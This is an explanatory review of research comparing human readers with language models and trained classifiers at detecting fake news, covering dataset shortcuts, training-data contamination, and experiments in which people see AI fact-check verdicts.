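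This is compatible with the *Nature* results. If searching makes people more inclined to believe every story, each story's average rating rises but the ranking stays much the same, and a higher cutoff can correct for the shift. People who search individually also find different pages, so some of their mistakes cancel out. Workers who all review the same links may be misled by the same bad source, which could explain why that arrangement helped less.

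## Trials of people against language models

A language model needs no labelled examples, so researchers can give it the same stories and the same question as a person. In earlier comparisons, the classifier had the unfair advantage of training on hundreds of articles of the kind it was tested on. A language model may still have an unfair advantage if its training data included the test stories or articles debunking them. Most published trials also used models from 2023 and 2024, which are several generations old by December 2026, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models perform.

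### The Penn State competition

In spring 2024, 110 members of Pennsylvania State University used chatbots to write 252 fake news stories for the *Fake-a-thon*, a contest run by the university's Center for Socially Responsible AI. The best story won $500. Entrants had to explain why their stories were false, which leaves little doubt that the stories were correctly labeled as fake.

*Have LLMs Reopened the Pandora's Box of AI-Generated Fake News?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports how well people and GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, could spot these fakes. A separate group of 84 people, nearly all students, each judged nine fake and nine real stories without using the internet. Three people judged each fake. The real stories came from a pool of 35 published by outlets such as CNN and the *New York Times*. GPT-4o judged the same stories, both in the batches of 18 that people saw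 and one at a time.

People and GPT-4o each caught about 60% of the fakes. According to the paper's summary, language models were "~68% more effective" at detecting real news, which is their relative advantage over people, not their accuracy. The figures below are estimates calculated from that advantage and the paper's statistical tables.

| | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Fake stories labelled fake | 61% | 60% |
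| Real stories labelled real | 53% | 90% |
| Accuracy | 57% | 75% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.35 | 1.53 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.10 | +0.51 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's detection of fakes was "subpar" and no better than people's, but GPT-4o was much better at telling fake stories from real ones. Both caught 61% of the fakes. The students also rejected nearly half of the real stories, so they were not far from guessing, while GPT-4o rejected only a tenth. The bell-curve model predicts that GPT-4o would have caught about 93% of the fakes if it had been as suspicious as the students. However, a different prompt may not be able to make it that suspicious without also making it less discerning.

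The reported p-value for GPT-4o's lead on real news (below 10⁻²⁶) is too small, because the test treats 84 rounds of verdicts on the same 35 stories as independent. Still, the 37-point gap is too large to be explained by the choice of stories.

### Forewarning and memory

Wang and colleagues suspect that people rejected so many real stories because they knew they were looking for fakes. That is plausible, but the study had no unwarned group for comparison. GPT-4o's prompt also mentioned fakes, calling the model an expert in fake news detection and asking whether the article was fake or real, yet the model tended to answer "real". Forewarning therefore can't explain the whole difference. But because the participants were forewarned, their recall of 61% is a poor guide to how many such fakes people would notice in a news feed, where nobody tells them that half the items are false.

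GPT-4o's training further complicates the comparison. The researchers attribute its success with real stories to training on published news. They had deliberately picked unusual real stories that annotators were unlikely to know, which removed the advantage people usually get from following the news. GPT-4o may still have had that advantage because it was trained on a large part of the web. The fakes were new, so GPT-4o could not have read them before.

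In the table, GPT-4o has a big lead over people on real stories and none on fakes. It may have memorized the real stories during training, or it may be good at telling real stories from fake ones but inclined to call stories real. Testing it on real stories published after its training data ended could have distinguished between these explanations.

Participants could also have used pictures as a shortcut, because all 35 real stories had one but only 63 of the 252 fakes did. Someone who called every story without a picture fake would have scored about 87%. The students evidently didn't notice this. GPT-4o did at least as well when it saw the stories one at a time and couldn't compare them, so the shortcut probably doesn't explain its lead either.

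Local news was the only subject on which people clearly did better. The competition produced 24 fake stories without images about the university's surroundings and similar local matters. A majority of the three annotators caught 16 of them, and GPT-4o caught 7. That gap is about 2.8 standard errors, but it is the largest among eight topics and compares only three annotators with one model. Local readers would know, for instance, whether a building exists, while a model's training data may contain almost nothing about it.

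The difficulty of the fakes also mattered. GPT-4o caught 77% of 300 political fakes that an older ChatGPT model had written with little human help, compared with 60% of the competition entries. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash caught 69% of the competition entries, and a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 caught 39%. Without the models' false positive rates, we can't tell whether Gemini was better than GPT-4o at distinguishing fake news from real or just labeled more items fake.

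### A panel chosen with the answer key

*Performance of Large Language Models in the Cognitive Analysis of Misinformation* (Wojtczak, McQuire and colleagues, *JMIR Infodemiology*, 2026) reports that people narrowly outperformed language models. In the study, 25 students at the University of Bristol rated posts from X on a five-point scale, where a 4 or 5 counted as a verdict of misinformation. Four OpenAI models answered the same questions. The labels came from fact-checkers' verdicts and cover any false claim, not just fabricated news.

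The human score of 70.1% comes from a panel of 18 of the 25 students. The researchers chose the panel by combining several methods, one of which kept annotators whose verdicts had matched the labels often enough. They then scored the panel against the same labels, which can inflate the score.

The mix of posts is a bigger problem. The paper describes the set as 88% misinformation, but the models' scores fit a set of 61 posts, 44 of them misinformation. If so, calling every post false would score 72.1%, which is better than the panel. The counts also let readers calculate the false positive rates and what each accuracy would be on a balanced set.

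| | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy | Accuracy on a balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 61% | 29% | 64% | 66% |
| GPT-4o mini | 59% | 35% | 61% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 53% | 62% | 58% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 82% | 71% | 67% | 56% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, told to reason in steps | 85% | 59% | 72% | 63% |
| Panel of 18 students | 92% | 80–90% | 70% | 51–56% |

The ranking nearly reverses. The panel comes last because it flagged almost everything, and GPT-3.5, the oldest model, comes first. With only 17 true posts, one post changes a false positive rate by 6 points, so the order of the models could easily change with a new set of posts. But the panel's higher accuracy isn't evidence that people were better at telling true posts from false ones.

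Even on plain accuracy, whether the panel beat GPT-4 Turbo depends on which of the paper's figures is used. The abstract reports 67.2% for the model when told to reason in steps, but the detailed results report 72.1% for the same prompt, two points above the panel.

By contrast, *Who Detects Better?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Cognitive Science Society's annual conference, found that language models were generally more accurate than people. The researchers gave five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, 346 questions containing five kinds of error, such as mistakes of logic or common sense. They also tested 251 people. The models' answers lacked depth where the task called for reasoning.

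The study used questions rather than news stories, so it tests whether people notice a flawed premise. That skill is useful to readers, but a well-made fake has no flaw in its logic. Nothing about a $99 games console is illogical, for example. If every question contained an error, the test also can't distinguish a sharp reader from one who objects to everything.

### Readers and machine-written news

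In other studies, language models write the news and only people judge it, so these studies don't compare people with detectors. People also don't answer the same question in every study.

Loth and colleagues used the online platform JudgeGPT to ask people about authorship and truth separately, and the results are mainly about authorship. The texts came from six models, and the average authorship rating for each was close to the middle of the scale. People who said they knew more about fake news judged truth somewhat more accurately (a correlation of 0.29). Judgments improved over the first 15 to 20 texts and got worse after about 30, when people increasingly answered "fake".

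The finding that people can't recognise machine text is less secure than the sample of 1,054 participants suggests. About 98% of the texts were machine-written, so only roughly 46 of the 2,318 judgments were of human-written texts. With so few, the study could have missed a difference of a third of a standard deviation. The reported counts are also inconsistent. The paper gives a minimum of 5 judgments per participant and a median of 12, but 2,318 judgments among 1,054 people is an average of 2.2. It reports correlations and average ratings for judgments of whether the texts were true, but no accuracy, so it provides no human baseline for a fake news detector.

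Schlippe, Wölfel and Mabokela (2025), in *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News*, asked people to judge whether news articles were true. They had GPT-4o write a false version of each of ten real articles about South Africa. Then 56 South Africans and 33 people from other countries rated all twenty articles from 1 ("definitely fake") to 5 ("definitely true").

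The paper reports that ratings differed from the ideal answer by an average of 52% of the largest possible error. This isn't an error rate, and someone who answered 3 every time would get 50%.

| | Mean rating of true articles | Mean rating of fake articles |
|---|---|---|
| South Africans | 3.41 | 3.49 |
| Other participants | 2.92 | 3.19 |

Both groups rated the fakes as slightly more believable than the originals. Schlippe and colleagues describe South Africans as better at recognising true news and worse at recognising fake news. Since neither group could tell the two apart, this means South Africans were more trusting of both, an explanation the researchers also suggest.

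The fakes were unusually subtle, however. In the published example, a police commissioner accuses senior officials of working with a criminal syndicate, as he did in real life. GPT-4o kept the accusation and added unnamed insiders who attribute it to a personal vendetta. Much of the article is still true, and it is debatable whether its central claim is fabricated. Ten such articles can't show how well people would spot cruder fakes.

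By far the largest of these studies, Stefkovics and Gere's *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news* (2026), tested whether people believe machine-written fakes more readily than human-written ones. It surveyed about 27,000 people in 27 European countries in May and June 2025. Each person saw eight short items about the war in Ukraine. Four were written by people and four by GPT-4o, which had expanded a headline into a short text and added a picture. Half of each set was real and half was fake. Participants weren't told who or what had written each item until the end.

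People rated 57% of the real items and 34% of the fake ones as mostly or completely real, which gives an accuracy of about 61% on a balanced set, close to the Copenhagen study's 60%. Counting real and fake items together, they believed 47% of those written by GPT-4o and 44% of those written by humans. With so many participants, this 3-point gap is well beyond chance for these items, but there were only 24 of them, and a different 24 might reverse it. Results were almost the same in countries bordering Russia or Ukraine as in the others.

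The participants didn't have to say whether a machine had written an item. Their similar ratings show that machine authorship didn't make the news less believable, but they may still have recognised some items as machine-written.

### When the model has already seen the story

A detector's test score shows how well it would do on new stories only if its training data didn't contain the answers. A language model's training text may include the original report of a true story, the fact-check of a false one, or the test set with its labels. Researchers call this overlap leakage or contamination.

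Suppose a model is right about 65% of unfamiliar stories and 95% of the ones it remembers. If it remembers 30% of a test, its score is

$$0.7 \times 65 + 0.3 \times 95 = 74\%$$

Readers who score 70% would lose to this model on the test and beat it on new stories.

Public datasets are the most likely to leak into a model's training data. *DCR* (2025) looked for signs of leakage from LIAR2, a set of statements from 2007 to 2023 with six possible labels. On its contamination scale, a mid-sized version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 scored 57% before any deliberate exposure to the dataset, and the smallest version scored zero. Leakage doesn't guarantee high accuracy, since even the best models in the study labelled only about half of the statements correctly after training on the test data.

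The usual remedy is to test a model on stories published after its knowledge cutoff, the date on which its training data supposedly ends. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026), a paper on a physics exam, explains why this may not be enough. The cutoff usually describes the first and largest stage of training, and developers can add newer material later. It is safer to use stories published after the model's release.

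New claims can sometimes be checked using older facts. In *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 901 claims from fact-checks published in the last quarter of 2025. They asked six models to write a fact-check of each claim from memory, then compared the evidence in it with the evidence in the professional fact-check. For between 17% (GPT-5.2) and 29% (Qwen3.5) of the claims, the match was close enough to suggest that the model already had the evidence it needed. One example was the claim that Barron Trump had announced a run for the Senate in 2028, which could be checked against his birth year and the minimum age for senators.

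All six models were 5 to 11 points more accurate on claims that their training data seemed to cover, even though they could search the web for every claim. Most claims weren't in this group, so multiplying each model's gap by its share of covered claims gives an inflation of only 1 to 3 points in accuracy on the whole test. The inflation is probably larger on older test sets, where far more of the answers are in the training data. The covered claims may also have been easier, in which case part of the gap isn't inflation.

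This kind of knowledge also probably should not count as leakage when models are compared with people. A reader who knows that senators must be at least 30 may use that fact, and presumably a model may too. Remembering the published verdict is different, because it would not help with a new fake, which has no published verdict yet.

### Tests with the models of 2026

No published trial seems to have asked the models of 2026 and a proper sample of readers to pick out the fake items in the same fresh news. Some recent studies test models on fresh material, and others test both people and models.

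*LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested models without live search. Its first edition has 4,392 claims about events in November 2025. A language model wrote the claims from news reports, and people then checked them. The tested models labelled each claim real, fake or ambiguous, using evidence the researchers supplied with different cutoff dates.

| Model | Evidence up to 3 days before the event | Up to the day | Up to 3 days after |
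|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 52% | 80% | 82% |
| GPT-5.1 | 52% | 79% | 81% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 76% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 72% | 74% |

Guessing would score 33%. Most of the gain came by the day of the event, when the first reports were available. GPT-5.2 scored only 3 or 4 points higher than GPT-4o, so with good evidence, the choice of model mattered less than the date of the evidence. Xu and colleagues also replace real names with invented ones to test whether a model relies on the supplied evidence. If it does, its verdict should stay the same. People checked the labels, but nobody measured how well an ordinary reader would do with the same evidence.

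Among tests with web search, the best controlled results come from He et al., who picked out 154 claims that none of their six models seemed to know about. Gemini 3 Flash labelled 64% correctly and GPT-5.2 labelled 52%. Both did worse than answering "refuted" every time, which would score 68% because 105 of the claims were false. Average F1 across the three possible labels penalises giving the same answer every time. On that measure, the best model scored 56%, while always answering "refuted" would score 27%. These scores can't be compared with the 60–70% that readers get on true-or-false headlines, because the claims often involved pictures or video and the possible labels included "not enough evidence".

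Search can also leak the answer, because a search run months after a claim appeared may return the fact-check unless the researchers block it, as ZoFia's developers did. A fair comparison would need the same restriction for people and models.

The recent studies that do include people had other aims. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) compares how 522 people and language models rated the accuracy of political headlines, but to test whether the models respond as people do, so a model that copied every human mistake would do very well. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) examines how the wording of Chinese headlines sways models. It had 20 human participants, which the paper describes as too few to show that people and models are equivalent.

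The newest models have been tested on authorship. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) used 1,000 American news and opinion articles published on 10 and 11 November 2026, after the release of every detector in the test. Claude Fable 5.2 identified 95.2% of the articles labelled machine-written and wrongly flagged 1.8% of those labelled human. Claude Opus 5.5 identified 77.1% and wrongly flagged 3.4%. The labels came from Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text, so the figures measure agreement with another detector and don't reveal any mistakes the two share. Still, Fable 5.2 seems to pick up something missed by JudgeGPT's participants, who read the output of much older models. The test didn't cover whether any of the articles was false.

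## Audits of what detectors' test scores measure

A language model's test score can overstate its ability to spot fake news if the test stories were in its training data. Detectors can also score too high on new stories if they learned shortcuts from their training articles. To look for shortcuts, researchers remove suspected ones, or make the test articles differ from the training articles in a chosen way, and measure how far the score falls.

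### A perfect score without reading the articles

In September 2026, the independent researcher Yuvraj Verma published *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, an audit of the popular ISOT dataset, also called "Fake and Real News". The dataset contains 21,417 real articles, all from Reuters, and 23,481 fake ones from websites that fact-checkers had flagged. The labels therefore describe who published an article, so a detector can identify the real ones by recognising Reuters, without assessing whether a story is true.

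A detector doesn't need to read the story, because each article comes with a subject field that is always "politicsNews" or "worldnews" for real articles and always something else, such as "left-news", for fake ones. A classifier that saw only this field labelled every test article correctly. Dates also identify 2,926 of the fake articles, which fall outside the period that the real ones cover.

The text contains two more obvious shortcuts. Nearly all the real articles include the tag "(Reuters)", and the dataset has thousands of duplicates, so 19.4% of the test articles also appear word for word in the training set. Verma removed these in turn and retrained a simple classifier that assigns weights to words and word pairs.

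| What the classifier could use | F1 |
|---|---|
| Subject field only | 1.000 |
| Text, with duplicates and Reuters tags | 0.994 |
| Text without Reuters tags | 0.989 |
| Text without duplicates | 0.987 |
| Text without either | 0.981 |

The duplicates and tags together had added only 1.2 points. Another simple classifier was still 99.1% accurate on the cleaned articles.

Most of what remained was house style. The words that counted most towards "real" included "said" and the names of weekdays, which are typical of agency reports. The top words for "fake" included "video", "featured image" and "Getty", which are leftovers from web pages and picture credits. Deleting the 1,000 most influential words still left an F1 of 0.926, so removing a list of giveaway words would not clean this dataset.

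Verma then trained the classifiers on American politics and general news and tested them on other subjects, mainly world news. The best simple classifier's recall fell from 98.8% to 95.0%, and its false positive rate rose from 0.6% to 5.5%. Its F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.81, mostly because fakes made up only 12% of the new test set instead of 46%. With the original mix, F1 would have been 0.94. The test was still easier than it could have been, because the real articles again came from Reuters.

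DistilBERT, a small neural language model, did better than the simple classifiers on the ordinary test, with an F1 of 0.999. On the new subjects, it labelled about 77% of the real articles fake. Its F1 of 0.9995 on held-back articles from the subjects it trained on gave no sign of this problem. Verma concludes that a more powerful model only exploits the shortcut more efficiently. That may not be true in general, because *Transforming Fake News* (Blackledge and Atapour-Abarghouei, 2021) found that models of this kind did slightly better than simpler ones on unfamiliar data, by up to 4.9% in F1.

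Finally, Verma tested the ISOT-trained detectors on LIAR, a collection of short political statements that PolitiFact had checked. Their AUC was between 0.54 and 0.57, close to guessing, and none was as accurate as labeling every statement real. This is strong evidence that they had learned little about truth in general. But the LIAR statements average 18 words and the ISOT articles 415, so some of the failure could be due to the change in format, as Verma acknowledges.

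### Why random splits hide shortcuts

Researchers usually shuffle a dataset, train a detector on most of it and test it on the rest. If the dataset has 1,000 articles from one outlet, all labelled unreliable, about 800 might go into the training set and 200 into the test set. A detector that has learned to recognise the outlet's style will label those 200 correctly. This shortcut works equally well on both sets, so the test score can't distinguish it from an ability to spot unreliable news.

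In *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021) examined a large dataset that labels every article by its website's reputation. Because the *Daily Mail* is labeled unreliable, so is its accurate report that the politician Roy Moore was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen. A neural detector was 96.9% accurate when the researchers split articles randomly between training and testing, but only 80.4% accurate on websites it hadn't trained on. The second figure is an average of five runs, which ranged from below 60% to above 90% depending on which websites the researchers held out.

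They also trained the detector again after assigning the websites' labels at random, so the labels no longer reflected reliability. It still scored 95.0% with a random split, which it could only have done by memorising which label went with which website. The drop on unfamiliar websites suggests that the detector also relied largely on memory when the labels were genuine, though the random-label test alone doesn't prove this.

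In some datasets, detectors can also score higher by recognizing the event a post is about. *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks* (Wu and Hooi, 2022) describes a set of Twitter posts that includes 80 about the death of the actor Paul Walker. All 80 are labeled "true", and 78 contain his name. A random split puts some of them in the training set and others in the test set, so a detector can learn to associate his name with the label "true". When the researchers kept all posts about an event in the same set, the accuracy of eight detectors fell from 74–89% to 31–43%. With four possible labels, guessing would score about 25%.

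Labelling whole events also produces mistakes. Snopes rejected a claim about the downed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 because of a fabricated image. The dataset's automatic search then found a post with similar keywords that linked to a genuine Reuters photograph, and that post was labelled "false" too.

An article's topic can reveal its label even when the articles come from many outlets. In FakeNewsNet, the collection of political and entertainment stories that ZoFia's developers used, Zhou and colleagues found that the strongest predictors of unreliable news included the words "Brad", "Pitt" and "Jenner". Fact-checkers had investigated many rumours about celebrities, while the reliable articles covered a wider range of subjects. A simple classifier given only the headlines was about 78% accurate, compared with 81% for a neural model that was also given the articles.

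Splitting training and test data by date has mixed effects on detectors' scores. *It's about Time* (2023) reports that rumour detectors always scored higher on random splits than on chronological ones. In *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets* (2023), the best detector's accuracy on one Twitter dataset fell by at least 39.4%, and detectors succeeded only on posts very similar to those in the training set. But a chronological split barely affected Verma's classifiers, and Zhou and colleagues found no clear decline when they tested their detector on articles from the following year.

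This is probably because posts about one rumour tend to appear close together, so splitting the data by date also separates the events. But a publisher's house style can last for years, so a news detector that passes a test on later articles may still depend on recognising publishers.

### Cheaper ways to look for shortcuts

Some checks work even when researchers lack the information to split a dataset by source or event. Verma recommends training a classifier on everything except the text, counting duplicates, and training on only 1–2% of the articles. On ISOT, training on 543 articles gave an F1 of 0.933, which suggests that the task is easier than checking facts should be. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (2024) describes a test of whether individual keywords predict the labels far better than chance. The test flags six datasets of short claims and six of longer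 texts.

A more direct method is to reverse a suspected shortcut. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, did this with tone, for example. They trained detectors on data in which false items mostly sounded negative and true ones mostly sounded positive, then tested them on data with the opposite pattern. On one set of Twitter rumours, a neural detector's accuracy fell from 90% to 31%. A detector that ignored tone would have scored about the same as usual, and guessing would have scored about 50%, so this detector must have been relying on tone.

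The same reversal lowered accuracy on Pérez-Rosas and colleagues' celebrity stories from 89% to 78%, and on their six-domain set from 100% to 88%. Judging by the percentages, the test sets were probably very small, so each drop may amount to only a few articles. Wan and colleagues also found that restyled text can badly mislead trained detectors. Two prompted language models lost less accuracy, but they were only 54% and 59% accurate before the restyling.

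Detectors that search for evidence can take a different shortcut by copying a published verdict. To prevent this, *RAEGNet* (2026) removed fact-checks, copies of the article and any other page that stated a verdict, first with keyword rules and then with a language model to catch less obvious cases. It kept later reports about the event itself, because a detector still has to compare those with the story.

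### True stories in a machine's style

A detector can also label an article fake because it is written in the style of a language model. Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, trained ten detectors on real articles written by people and fake ones written by people or ChatGPT. Every machine-written article in the training set was therefore fake. They then tested the detectors on real articles that ChatGPT had paraphrased. These are the results for one detector on entertainment news.

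| Articles | Labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| Fake, written by ChatGPT | 99.9% |
| Fake, written by people | 78.0% |
| Real, written by people | 80.9% |
| Real, paraphrased by ChatGPT | 24.2% |

The detector labeled three-quarters of the paraphrased true stories fake. The other nine detectors did better on these stories, but even the best got only 58% of them right. High recall on machine-written fakes is therefore no evidence that a detector can tell whether a story is true. Such a detector could reject much of the accurate reporting from a newsroom that uses a chatbot to polish its copy.

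Adding paraphrased real articles to the training set largely solved the problem in this test. The detector in the table then labelled 90.7% of the paraphrased articles correctly, and the share of human-written fakes it caught rose from 78.0% to 84.5%. The bias depends on the contents of the training set and can go in the opposite direction, as it did in the experiments by Su, Cardie and Nakov.

### Does any of the style carry over?

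Researchers had evidence about the limits of style well before these audits. In *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News*, Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues (2017) studied 1,627 articles from nine political publishers, which BuzzFeed journalists had checked claim by claim. Three of the publishers were mainstream, three were hyperpartisan (extremely one-sided) on the left and three on the right. The researchers always tested their classifier on publishers it hadn't trained on, so recognising a familiar house style couldn't help it.

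Classification by writing style separated hyperpartisan from mainstream articles with 75% accuracy but hardly separated fake from real ones. The researchers ran the fake-news test only on hyperpartisan articles, because the mainstream publishers had almost no fakes. Accuracy was 55%, lower than the 61% that answering "real" every time would have scored. On a balanced set, the classifier's accuracy would have been about 53%.

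These two results show how a detector can seem to recognise fake news when it is recognising partisan writing. The hyperpartisan publishers produced 97% of the fakes, and the classifier identified 89% of hyperpartisan articles. If it flagged true and false articles from these publishers equally often, it would catch nearly 90% of the fakes but also reject nearly 90% of the publishers' true stories. In the abstract of the published version, Potthast and colleagues write that "stylometry is no silver bullet", referring to the statistical analysis of writing style.

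Przybyła (2020) argued in *Capturing the Style of Fake News* that earlier studies had too little data and that some stylistic signs carry over to new publishers. The study used 103,219 pages from 223 websites. One detector used only features such as sentence length, grammatical patterns and categories of emotional words, leaving out individual words that might reveal a topic or source.

| Detector | Random split | New topics | New websites |
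|---|---|---|---|
| Style features | 93% | 92% | 81% |
| Neural network that averages over sentences | 90% | 89% | 83% |
| Words and phrases | 99% | 99% | 71% |
| BERT, a general language model | 99.8% | 99.7% | 80% |

On new websites, the style detector's accuracy fell 12 percentage points to 81%, while the accuracy of the detector based on words and phrases fell 28 points. Since 81% is well above guessing, something about style carries over to new websites. However, only 18 of the websites were credible, so each round of testing had only about four unfamiliar credible ones. BERT also did nearly as well as the style detector, so the careful choice of features may have mattered less than the random-split scores suggest.

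A bigger limitation is that Przybyła labelled websites rather than individual stories. If a fake news site published a true story in a sensational style, flagging that story counted as correct. The results show that disreputable websites share a style, which is useful for deciding which sites to examine. They don't show that false stories differ in style from true ones on the same site.

Potthast and colleagues came closer to testing that, because journalists had checked each article and all the articles in the test came from partisan publishers. They had fewer than 300 fakes, including articles that mixed true and false claims, so their result doesn't rule out a weak signal. Pérez-Rosas and colleagues' word categories, which transferred slightly between datasets, may reflect such a signal. But style can also mislead a detector about a whole genre. In *Localization of Fake News Detection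 via Multitask Transfer Learning* (2019), for example, a classifier labelled a Philippine gossip article fake because it read like clickbait, although it wasn't necessarily false.

### What shortcuts do to comparisons with people

People who judge articles in an experiment may recognise Reuters and trust it, which would also be sensible elsewhere, but they can't know that the phrase "featured image" appears mostly in the dataset's fake articles. A detector trained on the dataset has learned this, so its lead over people may disappear on new stories.

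Przybyła's results show roughly how much the choice of test split could change the gap between readers and detectors. A reader with 70% accuracy, about what people score in headline experiments, would trail the detector based on words and phrases by 29 points on the random split but by 1 point on new websites. The comparison is only illustrative, because no readers judged those pages and the labels described websites rather than individual pages.

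Schuster and colleagues compared people with their detector on about 100 articles from each of two tests. The detector had an F1 of 0.71 at judging whether machine-written additions to news articles were true, compared with 0.68 for one volunteer and 0.84 for a second who could consult outside sources. Some of the detector's success may have come from relying on length, since false statements tended to be longer and a classifier using only length was 56% accurate. The detector's accuracy fell from 71% to 62% on short false answers.

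On human-written articles altered only by two negations, the detector's F1 was 0.53, while people scored 0.74. People still missed 41% of the altered articles, even though the researchers had highlighted the negations for them. The study had too few participants for these scores to serve as a general human baseline, but they do show that the detector went from matching people to scoring far below them when the writing style offered almost no clues.

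## Experiments in which people see a detector's verdict

A detector can improve readers' judgment only if some of them change their minds when it disagrees with them. Those changes can correct mistakes or replace right answers with wrong ones, so readers may not do better with a detector's help even if it is more accurate than they are.

### Verdicts that were right 70% of the time

In *User Perceptions of Automatic Fake News Detection*, Tafur and Sarkar (2023) ran an early test with 40 Mechanical Turk workers. Each worker judged 40 short articles, half of them fake, and saw a detector's verdict on 20 of them. The detector was imaginary, and the researchers supplied correct verdicts for 14 of those 20 articles and random verdicts for the other six.

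| | Fake articles judged correctly | Real articles judged correctly | All articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verdict | 63% | 58% | 60.5% |
| With a verdict | 75% | 61% | 68% |
| Verdict correct | 86% | 72% | 79% |
| Verdict wrong | 51% | 34% | 42.5% |

Seeing the detector's verdicts raised people's accuracy by 7.5 percentage points, or about three standard errors. Most of the gain was on fake articles. People who saw the verdicts were 68% accurate, still slightly less than the detector would have been alone.

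Participants agreed with the detector's wrong verdicts 57.5% of the time, and four of the 40 followed the detector every time. But people who saw no verdict were wrong 39.5% of the time, so not all of these errors came from trusting the detector. If the articles with right and wrong verdicts were equally hard, wrong verdicts changed about 30% of the judgments that would have been right, and correct verdicts changed about 47% of those that would have been wrong.

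A correct verdict therefore raised accuracy by about 18 points, and a wrong one lowered it by about as much. At that rate, even a detector that was right slightly more than half the time would help. A real detector would probably help less than this, because it tends to misjudge some of the same stories as readers and can't correct their mistakes on those. People might also stop following a detector that was wrong so often.

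### ChatGPT's verdicts on 40 headlines

A much larger experiment used verdicts from a real system and found no benefit. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, 2023) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. About half of the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it. Some saw only the headlines. Others also saw a fact-check by ChatGPT 3.5, could click to see it, or saw a fact-check written by a person.

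ChatGPT labeled 90% of the false headlines false. It gave uncertain answers for 65% of the true ones and labeled another 20% false. The last column below compares belief among people who always saw ChatGPT's answers with belief among people who saw only the headlines.

| Headline | ChatGPT's answer | Number of headlines | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 3 | not significant |
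| True | Unsure | 13 | not significant |
| True | False | 4 | −12.8 |
| False | Unsure | 2 | +9.1 |
| False | False | 18 | not significant |

Discernment fell by 4.5 points, which could be due to chance (95% interval: −10.0 to +0.9). The four true headlines that ChatGPT mislabelled and the two false ones it was unsure about account for about 3.5 of those points. The increase in belief when ChatGPT was unsure is based on only two headlines, so it might not appear with other stories.

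The bottom row is more surprising. ChatGPT correctly rejected 18 false headlines, yet its answers didn't significantly reduce belief in them.

ChatGPT's answers contained more information than participants used. Someone who rejected every headline it called false and accepted all the others would have judged 34 of the 40 correctly, or 85%. Of the 15 headlines it was unsure about, 13 were true, but participants had no way of knowing that. DeVerna and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT may have done better on the false headlines because they were older and more likely to be in its training data. If so, ChatGPT would also be unsure about new fakes, and the same rule would accept them.

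Fact-checks written by a person raised discernment by 18 points, mainly because people believed more of the true headlines. This isn't a fair comparison of human and machine fact-checkers, because the human-written checks were always right, opened with a plain verdict and included whether the publisher was trustworthy, and their readers took part a year later than everyone else. Still, the result suggests readers will respond to clear and correct verdicts.

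Letting people choose whether to see ChatGPT's answer didn't help either. When ChatGPT had correctly called a headline false, people who chose to see its answer were 29 percentage points more likely to believe the headline than people who didn't. They may have chosen to see answers for headlines they already believed, so this doesn't show that the answers misled them.

The original participants took part in March 2023, and ChatGPT gave its verdicts without searching the web. Models that can search should give uncertain verdicts on far fewer true stories. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people respond to uncertain or wrong verdicts than of how useful a current model would be.

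Short labels may also have modest effects. In the human data used by *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, 244 people saw AI labels ranging from "Inaccurate" to "Accurate" and 278 saw none. The labels raised accuracy ratings slightly on average and explained about 0.3% of the variation not explained by other factors in the analysis. This figure could understate the labels' effects, because increases in belief for some headlines and decreases for others partly cancel out.

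### Four weeks with a chatbot

People who regularly rely on a detector may learn from it or lose practice. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, tested this at the MIT Media Lab with 67 people, who completed three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged four news items, each a headline with a picture. They then discussed the items with a chatbot that combined GPT-4o with Google search, judged them again, and finally judged new items on their own.

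The study became known for two results, an improvement of 21 percentage points with the chatbot and a decline of 15.3 percentage points without it. These figures come from different comparisons.

| Comparison | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Same items, after the chatbot discussion compared with before it | +21.3 |
| New items at the end of a session, week 4 compared with week 0 | −15.3 |
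| Items at the start of a session, week 4 compared with week 0 | −6.8 |

The 15-point decline is measured from the end of the first session, when participants had already used the chatbot, not from "before the study started", as MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* says. Accuracy at the start of each session is a better measure of lasting unaided ability. It fell by 6.8 points, which could be due to chance (the interval runs from −15.3 to +1.7).

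The study also had no control group that did the same sessions without a chatbot, so it can't show that the chatbot caused either decline. In the 15.3-point decline, participants' accuracy fell by about 26 points on fake items but barely changed on real ones. If participants had become bored and clicked at random, they should have done worse on real items too. But harder fakes in the last session could have produced the same pattern, and the researchers had only 49 items to divide among the three sessions.

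The 21-point gain probably overstates the chatbot's usefulness, because the researchers removed six of their original 55 items after the chatbot labelled them incorrectly. When participants began with the wrong answer, they changed it in 81% of conversations. If they had followed wrong advice just as readily on the six removed items, the average gain would have been roughly 13 points.

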